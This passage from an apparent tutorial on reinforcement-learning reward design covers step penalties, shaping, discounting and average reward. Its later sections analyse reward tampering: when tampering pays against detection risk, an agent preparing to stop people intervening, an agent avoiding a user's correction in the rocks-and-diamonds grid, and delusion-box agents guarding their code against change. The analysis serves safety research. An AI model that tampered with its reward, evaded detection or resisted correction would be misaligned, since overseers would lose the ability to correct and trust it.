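In an environment with n states and predictable actions, the search with step costs takes at most on the order of n³ steps. Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no method that starts without knowing what the actions do has a better worst-case order. Their worst-case example is a row of states, each with one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to walk up the row again after each one. With ten states, this can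 take 165 steps whatever the method. An agent that builds a map as it goes never needs more steps than Q-learning, and in some other environments it needs far fewer.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ at 0.95. The agent learned faster with a penalty per step than with a reward at the goal. They calculated the action gap, the amount by which the best action's value exceeds the next best action's, as about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the step penalty. The gap is roughly twenty times as large with the penalty, so an error in the table of values is less likely to make a worse action look best.

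According to Matignon and colleagues, the benefit for exploration depends on whether the table's starting value is above or below r/(1 − γ), the return from collecting the ordinary step reward r for ever, and not on whether r is negative. If the starting value is higher, the values of tried actions fall below those of untried ones, so the agent moves on to something new. If the two are equal, it explores at random. If the starting value is lower, familiar actions look better than untried ones and the agent goes round in circles. A designer who prefers a goal reward can therefore get systematic exploration by starting the table slightly above zero. Matignon and colleagues tried this with a simulated mouse in a 20-by-20-cell maze. The mouse found the cheese sooner in the first trials, but it then kept exploring and took longer routes than necessary.

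*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (August 2026) describes a penalty that stopped exploration altogether. Agents had to find their way along a hidden path in a task called MysteryPath, and received a small penalty for each step off it. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the penalty doesn't change the highest possible return. Yet every type of neural network in the experiment had a final success rate of 0.00. The agents used all 128 steps of an episode moving around places they had already found to be safe.

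Koenig and Simmons penalized every step, including steps through places the agent already knew. The MysteryPath penalty applied only to mistakes, so an agent could avoid it by not exploring. The matching penalty caused no such collapse in another task, where the agent had nowhere to stay without being penalized. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations brought two of the network types back to success rates of 0.55 to 0.60, about the same as without the penalty.

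### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent that would otherwise seldom receive any. The agent may then collect these rewards and neglect the task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated cyclist that got a bonus for progress toward its destination and learned to ride in circles. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it closer and received no penalty for moving away.

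Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

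[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The later potentials cancel in the same way, leaving −Φ(s₀) and one term for the last state. That term is zero if the designer gives every end state a potential of 0. In a continuing task, the discount shrinks it to zero if the potentials are bounded. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

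In the corridor with the exit and the pit, let the potential be minus the distance to the exit, and 0 at both endings. Without discounting, each step toward the exit earns a bonus of 1, which cancels the step's cost, so the walk to the exit returns 0 instead of −10. Jumping into the pit takes the potential from −10 to 0, so its return also rises by 10, to 9 − P. The robot still jumps if P is below 9. Shaping gives the robot quicker feedback about the direction of the exit, but doesn't correct a penalty that was too small.

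Ng and colleagues also show that any bonus for moving between states that isn't derived from a potential may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Matignon and colleagues saw a related problem when they set the mouse's reward to the negative of its squared distance from the cheese. The mouse went into dead ends near the cheese and seldom got out, because every way back led through states that looked worse.

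For a Q-learner, adding potential-based bonuses has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting value of each table entry. Hints can therefore go into the starting table instead of the reward, as Matignon and colleagues recommend. When they put a distance hint in the table, the mouse learned faster and dead ends caused no problems, because experience gradually overwrote the hint.

Researchers still work on potential-based shaping for tasks with rare rewards, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025). But preserving the best policy does not guarantee fast learning. On their chain of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues rewarded a subgoal at every third state, choosing values that kept the target policy optimal. Learning was slower than with no subgoals when every subgoal had the same reward, and faster when the rewards increased toward the goal.

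### Setting the size of a penalty

An agent will accept a penalty whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. If the designer knows when accepting the penalty should be worthwhile, they can calculate how large to make it with simple arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that make up answers. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

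They propose to state a confidence threshold t with each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should say that it doesn't know.

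Whether this counts as a reward or a penalty makes no difference, because each question produces exactly one score. Adding 3 points to every outcome gives 4 for a correct answer, 3 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and leaves the threshold unchanged. The grader's accuracy does matter. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as the grader may sometimes accept a bluff. If it accepted one wrong answer in five, guessing would have a higher expected score than "I don't know" once confidence exceeded about 69%.

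Sometimes the designer knows the limit but not the price, as with the delivery robot that has to keep its average safety score at zero or above. The standard method rewards each run with

deliveries + λ × safety,

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training. The training program raises λ when average safety is below the limit, and lowers it, though never below zero, when there is safety to spare.

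A fast run (one delivery, safety −1) is worth 1 − λ, and a careful run (no deliveries, safety +1) is worth λ. The robot should always go fast when λ is below 0.5 and always be careful when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every mixture ties, so the reward still doesn't favor the half-and-half mixture that the designer wants. This is the failure of independence again, and an engineer might notice it during training. As λ moves back and forth around 0.5, the robot may swing between fast and careful. Its average over training can meet the limit even if its final policy does not. The designer should therefore test the final policy against the limit, or alternate between several policies saved during training.

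A limit also seems natural for side effects, since nobody can list everything a robot might break. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers either penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings or giving it a limited "budget" of change. Change is hard to measure, however. If the penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving things. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

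### The robot that closes its eyes

Amodei and colleagues illustrate many of the problems they discuss with a robot that cleans an office. The robot might close its eyes if its reward depends on not seeing any messes, or make more messes if it earns reward for each one it cleans up.

Suppose the office has five messes and the robot has ten steps. Cleaning up a mess or making one takes one step. In one design, the robot loses 1 at the end of each step for every mess its camera can see. In the other, it gains 1 for every mess that the camera sees it remove.

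| Policy | −1 per visible mess | +1 per mess removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean everything, then stop | −10 | 5 |
| Close its eyes at once | 0 | 0 |
| Clean everything, then spill and clean again | −13 | 7 |

A cleaning robot that is penalized for each mess its camera sees does best by closing its eyes, because it then gets no penalties. A robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes loses by closing its eyes, because it gets no credit for messes its camera can't see, but it gains by spilling things. Adding a constant to the reward at every step wouldn't help in either design, because all three runs last ten steps and their totals would change by the same amount.

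The designer can remove the incentive to spill by giving a reward of 1 for each fall in the number of visible messes and a penalty of 1 for each rise. As with a potential, making a mess and cleaning it up then gives a net reward of zero. A robot that cleans everything and stops gets 5, while one that keeps spilling gets 4 because its last step leaves a mess on the floor. But the robot can now also get 5 without cleaning anything by closing its eyes, which takes the count from five to zero in a single step.

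The program that computes the reward must therefore distinguish a clean floor from a missing picture, for example by counting a blank image as an office full of messes. The robot then gains nothing by disabling its camera, but it can still gain by interfering with the reward's inputs in other ways. Amodei and colleagues mention that the robot might cover a mess with something it can't see through, and the camera would then send a clear picture of a tidy room.

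## Choosing how much future reward counts

After setting the rewards and penalties, a designer still has to choose the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward, and at γ = 1 a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one. Changing γ can change the best policy even if every reward stays the same.

### Why designers discount

Designers discount future reward for several reasons, which don't all lead to the same discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish tasks where the discount is part of the problem from tasks where the designer adds it to make the problem easier to solve.

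How strongly an agent should prefer earlier reward is part of the definition of its problem. A trading program, for example, should value money now above the same money next year, because money now can earn interest. A discount factor of γ per year corresponds to an annual interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, so a γ of 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3%.

The chance that the task ends early also belongs to the problem. Suppose that after each reward there is a probability of 1 − γ that someone switches the robot off for good. The robot is sure to get its first reward R₁, but it gets R₂ only with probability γ and R₃ with probability γ². Its expected total, with no discounting at all, is

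R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + ...,

which is the discounted return. An agent with a γ of 0.99 therefore behaves as if it faced a 1% chance of shutdown at every step. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this reading may be inaccurate when the chance depends on what the agent does. A robot that is more likely to break on the stairs than in the corridor needs a different model.

In other tasks, the designer discounts future reward to keep the return finite. Without a discount, a robot that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite return, so the designer can't use the return to tell which is better. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20.

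Discounting also makes learning easier. Many algorithms repeatedly recalculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. With a discount, each full round of recalculation multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the values always converge. Distant rewards depend on many random events, so giving them less weight makes the agent's estimates less noisy, though more biased.

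These reasons can conflict. A robot that makes one decision per second and lasts ten years has a survival γ within a few billionths of 1, but its learning algorithm may work well only at 0.99 or below.

### Horizons and reversals

Two numbers make a discount factor γ easier to interpret. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of all the weights and the average length of a run that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The half-life, log(0.5)/log(γ), is the delay that halves a reward's weight.

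| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of the 100th reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.91 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight. Small changes in γ matter more as it approaches 1. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant reward by over 10%. Because γ applies per step, a robot that goes from one decision a second to ten looks only a tenth as far ahead in time, unless the designer raises γ, for example from 0.99 to about 0.999.

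Suppose an agent can have either a reward of 1 after one step or a reward of 10 after 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ, the early reward is worth 1 and the late one is worth 10γ¹⁹, so the agent should wait only if γ is above about 0.886. The late reward is worth 1.35 when γ is 0.9 and 0.46 when γ is 0.85. The same arithmetic applies if the late reward comes from tampering, so an agent with a higher γ has more reason to prepare to tamper.

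A discount can even make an agent give up on a goal it could reach. Georgiev and colleagues describe a row of six positions with the goal at the far end. The five moves toward the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at the start carries a penalty of 1 per step. Without a discount, the total penalty is 15 for reaching the goal and infinite for staying at the wall. With γ at 0.9, the total is about 11.4 for reaching the goal and only 10 for pushing against the wall forever, so the agent never leaves. With γ at 0.92, the agent goes to the goal, but a longer row might need a higher value.

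The maze robot earns +1 only at the exit, so it has a reason to hurry only if γ is below 1. With γ at 0.9, escaping on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and escaping on the twentieth is worth 0.14. But the discount also determines how much risk the robot will take to save time. Suppose a shortcut saves ten steps but may trap the robot for good. At γ = 0.9, the robot should take it whenever the chance of getting through is above 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At γ = 0.99, the chance has to be above about 90%. A designer who uses a penalty per step can choose separately how much to penalize delay and how much to penalize getting trapped.

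### Keeping to a plan

With a fixed γ, an agent doesn't change its plans merely because time has passed. Economists call this property time consistency. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. If the two years still have the same relative importance in 1957, the person will keep to the plan. If 1957 gains importance as it gets closer, the person will spend more that year than planned. Strotz shows that when the weight on a future date depends on its distance from the present, the person is sure to keep to the plan only if that weight shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time.

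People often don't discount by a fixed factor γ per week. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the example that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward k weeks away a weight of 1/(1 + κk), can produce this reversal. With κ at 1, $50 in three weeks is worth 12.5, which is less than 20. Three years earlier, the $50 is worth 0.31 and the $20 only 0.13. With a fixed γ, the extra three weeks multiply the value of the $50 by γ³ in both cases, so the preference can't reverse.

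An inconsistent schedule can leave an agent with no reward. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 now to 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. An agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next, and none to later ones, plans to wait one step and take the 2/3. When the next step comes, it sees 3/4 one step ahead and waits again. It waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.9 compares the discounted values 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075, 0.5832 and so on, decides to wait two steps for the 3/4, and does so. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon as the agent that waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in such programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these.

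They also prove that a schedule is consistent exactly when, at every age, the agent's weights for the remaining dates are its original weights multiplied by some positive constant. If the agent applies the same schedule at every age, counting from the present, only a fixed γ meets this condition. But the weights can also depend on the date itself. An agent with a known lifetime can count all rewards up to its last step equally and ignore any later ones. With power discounting, the reward at step t has a weight of t^(−β), where β is greater than 1, and the agent looks further ahead as it ages. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reports that simulated agents with fixed, hyperbolic and power discounting behaved as the theory predicts.

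Strotz saw two sensible responses for someone who knows their preferences will change. They can restrict their future choices, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan that their future self will follow. An artificial agent with an inconsistent discount schedule could have the same reason to restrict its future choices, which might make it harder to correct.

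Consistency is a good reason to avoid most other discount schedules, but it doesn't prove that a fixed γ matches what anyone values. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard discounting model in 1937, on the "arbitrariness" of the model's assumptions.

### A discount that depends on the situation

An agent can be consistent without using the same discount everywhere. Pitis starts from axioms of expected utility, adds conditions for planning over time, and derives the form

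U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U of the next state).

Here U is the value of taking action a in state s and then following a given plan. The discount Γ depends on the state and action. It may exceed 1 for some state-action pairs, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the need for this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back up. Suppose that from the high path, heading down at once is worth 70 and waiting one step first is worth 60, while from the middle path these values are 80 and 70. With a fixed γ of 0.9, the reward for a step along the high path has to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The reward for a step along the middle path has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever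 is worth −20. This ranks the middle path above the high one, the reverse of the designer's ranking. The high path comes out 10 below the middle path for every fixed γ.

It is difficult for one reward to represent both how bad it is to wait one step and how good it is to stay forever. Giving each path its own discount, Γ, adds a second number. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5 give 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for staying and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for waiting. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a Γ of 0.875 give 0 for staying and 70 for waiting.

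A varying discount can also represent a higher risk of breaking on the stairs, or the end of an episode, where Γ is 0. *AdaGamma* (2026) is a recent method that uses state-dependent discounting.

Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the best policy and its value correctly. A designer who is sure the agent will find the best policy can therefore keep a fixed γ. But as the cliff example shows, this reward may rank the other policies wrongly, and a real agent often ends up with one of those. A varying discount requires the designer to specify a second function. The agent can influence its discount by choosing where to go, so the designer has to protect both that function and the reward from tampering.

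### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

If nothing in the problem calls for a discount, the designer can rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless run. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes return to the start after five steps, going left averages 0.2 per step and going right averages 0.4. An agent with discount factor γ goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.841.

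Going right is the best policy at every γ from there up to 1. A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ close enough to 1, after David Blackwell, who studied such policies in 1962. At least one exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' returns is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so unless it is always zero, it can change sign only finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking stops changing above some value of γ.

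Blackwell-optimal policies also have the highest average reward. Every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal when γ is above a certain threshold, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an upper bound on that threshold in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A designer who knows all the rewards and probabilities can therefore choose a γ above the bound and use ordinary methods for discounted problems. A learning agent doesn't know these numbers, and the threshold varies from task to task. In one small grid, Dewanto and Gallagher found it to be about 0.83. Q-learning reached worse policies with a lower γ and learned more slowly with a higher one. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), the threshold can be very high even with only a few states.

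Average reward does not depend on anything that happens for only a limited time. A robot that wastes its first thousand steps and then works perfectly has the same average as one that works perfectly from the start. Blackwell optimality distinguishes the two because the lost rewards still lower the discounted return at any γ below 1. In an episodic task, where every reward after the episode ends is 0, all policies have an average reward of 0.

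Dewanto and Gallagher remedy this by treating the end of each episode as a step that takes the agent back to the start. The maze robot then earns a reward of 1 every 11 steps if it escapes in 10, and every 21 steps if it escapes in 20, so it has a reason to hurry without a discount or a step penalty.

### The dispute over discounted return as an objective

Naik, Sutton and colleagues argue that discounted return doesn't define an objective in large continuing tasks. By the usual definition, an optimal policy has the highest discounted return from every state. An agent that stores its policy in a table can represent such a policy. If there are too many states for a table, the agent needs a function approximator, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. These may not include the optimal one, and the definition then usually doesn't identify which of them is best.

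Suppose a network can represent only policies A and B. Starting at the loading dock, A's return is 8 and B's is 5. Starting at the office, A's return is 3 and B's is 6. Neither policy is better from both places, so the designer has to decide how much each place counts.

One option is to count only the states where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that an agent in a continuing task may never see those states again. Another is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, but then γ stops mattering. If the agent's current state follows this long-run distribution, so do all its later states, and every future reward has the same expected value, the policy's average reward r̄. The weighted discounted return is therefore

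r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + ... = r̄/(1 − γ),

which ranks policies by average reward whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly.

Q-learning can still fail to maximise average reward if γ is too low, because it chooses the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately. With a γ of 0.8, it would go left in the two-route example. Raising γ far enough toward 1 fixes this, but the designer doesn't know how far that is, and most algorithms become less stable as γ rises.

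The weak point in the argument is its dismissal of starting states. The expected discounted return from the start is a single number for each policy, so it defines a best policy among those a network can represent. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's settings to raise its return, commonly use it as their objective. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines the discounted objective this way too, but notes that average reward doesn't depend on where the agent starts. The start deserves special weight for a robot that someone switches on at the same dock every morning, or when the discount reflects interest or a real risk of shutdown.

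Average reward has technical problems too. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a tiny change in a policy can cause a large change in its average reward. A robot that earns 1 per step forever has an average of 1, but if it has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of falling into an inescapable pit where it earns nothing, its long-run average is 0. Its discounted return would hardly change. Naik and colleagues are right that "maximise discounted return" is an incomplete instruction for a neural network in a continuing task, but a designer can complete it by saying which states count.

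### Training with a shorter horizon

Even a designer who cares about the distant future may get a better policy by training with a lower γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained why this happens when an agent plans with a model estimated from data, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). At γ = 0, the best action depends only on the immediate reward, so if the agent knows the rewards, mistakes about what happens next can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model, which gives the planner more opportunities to overfit by choosing a policy that looks good only because of the model's errors.

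*POMRL* (2022) separates the discount an agent plans with from the one the designer uses to judge the result. Lowering the planning discount causes a loss by undervaluing the future, but it reduces the loss from having little data. With more data, the loss from limited data shrinks, so the best planning discount rises. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise reports that intermediate planning discounts work best and that the best one increases as the model becomes more accurate.

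Sometimes the algorithm works only with a lower γ than the goal calls for. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) aimed to maximize the total undiscounted reward in a task of limited length, but TD3, a standard algorithm, failed whenever γ was above 0.99. The paper proposes keeping the lower γ and learning a substitute reward that still leads to a high total. At a γ of 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

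A lower γ can also hide the benefits of gathering information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values learning about its situation. In two tasks that required several observations, the agents behaved identically at a γ of 0.9. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other. The differences were about the same with no discount.

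The designer should therefore treat the γ used in training as a setting to tune and compare the resulting policies over the period that matters. Researchers often do this already. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that experiments usually report the undiscounted total per episode, even when the algorithm maximises a discounted one.

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often set γ to 1. Each response is an episode, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, and the grader typically gives its score only at the end. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a γ of 0.99 would multiply the score by about 0.00004 at the first token, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. With γ at 1, the score counts in full at every token, so a correct answer also earns the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000. As with the maze robot, the reward doesn't favor finishing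 sooner unless the developer adds a penalty for length.

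## Working out when tampering with the reward pays

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, saw that rats kept returning to the part of a test box where they had received small electric currents in the brain. They then trained rats to press a lever for the current, and published the results in 1954. In later experiments, rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour for days. They crossed electrified grids to reach it, and some starved when food and stimulation were both available for only a limited time each day. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours.

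The rats didn't have to plan for this reward, because the experimenters had implanted the electrode and built the lever. An artificial agent might have to find or build its own way to trigger its reward, so its designer needs to know how much effort that would be worth to the agent.

### Routes to a higher number

An agent can change the program that computes its reward, or overwrite the reward it outputs. Everitt and colleagues count the rats' lever as an example of this tampering, and suggest that drugs people take for pleasure work similarly.

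The agent can also change the information that goes into the program. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid penalties is also changing its input. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a human example, since a headset is partly meant to convince the brain that the wearer is somewhere more interesting.

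If people train or update the reward function, the agent can interfere with their feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. They also mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to get more "likes". If that is true, and if the algorithms are meant to show people useful content, then some programs already tamper.

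### How long a preparation is worth it

Suppose honest work earns r on every step. Tampering earns nothing for k steps, while the agent prepares, and then the maximum reward m on every step forever. Honest work has a return of r/(1 − γ), and tampering has a return of γᵏm/(1 − γ). Tampering therefore pays when

γᵏ > r/m.

If honest work yields half the maximum reward, the longest worthwhile preparation for tampering is the number of steps it takes discounting to halve a reward's value, rounded down. The rats needed almost no preparation (k was close to zero), and even a one-second delay between pressing the lever and receiving the current can make rats press less.

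The agent may also get caught. Let p be the chance that someone catches it just as it finishes preparing. If that person switches the agent off for good, tampering pays only when (1 − p)γᵏ is greater than r/m. If they merely send it back to work, the condition is

γᵏ[(1 − p)m + pr] > r.

The table gives the longest preparation that pays, in steps, when r/m is 0.5.

| γ | No risk | 30% risk, then back to work | 30% risk, then switched off |
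|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 52 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 530 | 336 |

A 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter the agent at any γ if the punishment is permanent shutdown, but if the agent only goes back to work, only certain detection deters it at every γ. A higher reward for honest work also helps deter tampering. If r were 0.9 of the maximum, the limits in the "no risk" column would fall to 0, 10 and 105. In an undiscounted episode of T steps, tampering earns more than honest work when k is below T(1 − r/m), which is half the episode if r/m is 0.5.

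A continuing risk of discovery has a different effect. Suppose tampering works at once, but at each later step there is a 1% chance that someone notices and switches the agent off. If m is 1, the expected return from tampering is 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

| γ | Honest work (r = 0.5) | Tampering with a 1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 91 |

The agent with the longest horizon now does best by working honestly, because it has the most to lose. But it would also gain the most from making discovery impossible, which would be worthwhile as long as it took no more than 692 steps. A high γ therefore gives an agent a reason to tamper, and also to prepare carefully and stop people from intervening.

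### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to show how an agent might tamper with its reward function. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the user wants only diamonds in a goal area. At each step the reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are settings that can each be +1 or −1. Each setting has its own tile on the grid, and it flips when the agent stands on that tile. The program starts with the wrong settings, which reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them.

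| Settings | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: a = −1, b = +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction: a = +1, b = −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering: a = +1, b = +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A standard agent maximises its observed reward whatever produces it, so it does best by getting both settings to +1 and then collecting both kinds of object. At the start it only has to step on the diamond tile once and avoid the user, whose correction would make rocks a penalty again. With one diamond and one rock in place, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. Collecting a single diamond as intended would earn 1 per step, so r/m is 0.5, and the agent soon recovers the reward it loses on a detour of a few steps.

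In a second version of the grid, the agent tampers with the inputs. It sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

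These moves count as tampering only because the designer assumed the agent would leave the tiles alone. If the tiles were switches in a puzzle game, stepping on them would be good play.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

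In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the next arrangement of the objects, Θ₂ the next settings and R₂ the next reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

In the path through S₂, the agent earns reward by moving objects, as the designer wants. In the path through Θ₂, it earns reward by tampering with the settings. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. For both conditions to hold, a path of arrows must run from an action through the event to a reward. If no such path runs through the settings, the agent gains nothing by changing them.

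A path doesn't prove that the agent gains something, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. If the program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would have no reason to change the settings, even though the path through Θ₂ would still be there. A diagram can rule out an incentive, but showing that one exists requires the actual probabilities and rewards.

The diagrams also help separate tampering from ordinary curiosity. Suppose a robot uses a camera only to decide where to go. Every path from the camera to the reward then passes through the robot's later actions, so its only reason to adjust the camera is to get better information. If the reward program uses the same camera, a path also runs directly from the camera to the reward, and the robot may have a reason to fake the picture.

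Leaving an arrow out of a diagram assumes that one thing does not directly affect another. If an engineer omits the arrow from the can-collecting robot's gripper to the scale, the diagram will show no incentive for the robot to lean on the scale, but the robot may do so anyway. When the arrows are right, designers can use the diagrams to look for agents with no incentive to tamper.

### The delusion box

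In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compare four agents that value different things and have complete control over their inputs. The agents are variants of AIXI, an ideal learner that no computer can run. A "delusion box" sits between each agent and the world. At every step, the agent chooses an action for the world and a program for the box, and the box runs the program on whatever the world sends back.

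The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

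P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ at 0.5, this happens by the time P passes two-thirds.

A goal-seeking agent's program determines success from its observations, so the agent has the box produce observations in which it has reached the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets points for predicting its next observation, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Both agents stop seeing the world as it is, while the reward-seeking agent changes only the reward and can still see everything else.

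The fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. A signal it wrote itself teaches it little, so it has no lasting reason to use the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But an agent that only collects information has no particular reason to do what people want, even if it avoids the box.

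They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always gets a reward of 0. The original can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so it only needs to keep its code from being changed. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent built only to survive.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about which agents would use the box are not complete proofs, though they are written formally. Ring and Orseau mostly call them "statements" and "arguments". The result for the reward-seeking agent is the most secure, because it depends on little more than the inequality above.

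### When the agent can't tell which rewards are false

An agent trying to earn the intended reward would avoid the delusion box if it knew which rewards were false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that an agent cannot in general learn which rewards are false from the rewards alone. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows everything about the environment.

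One of their examples is a household robot that discovers standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Suppose the robot can also bake cakes and observes a reward of 1 for either activity. Two possible worlds fit these observations equally well.

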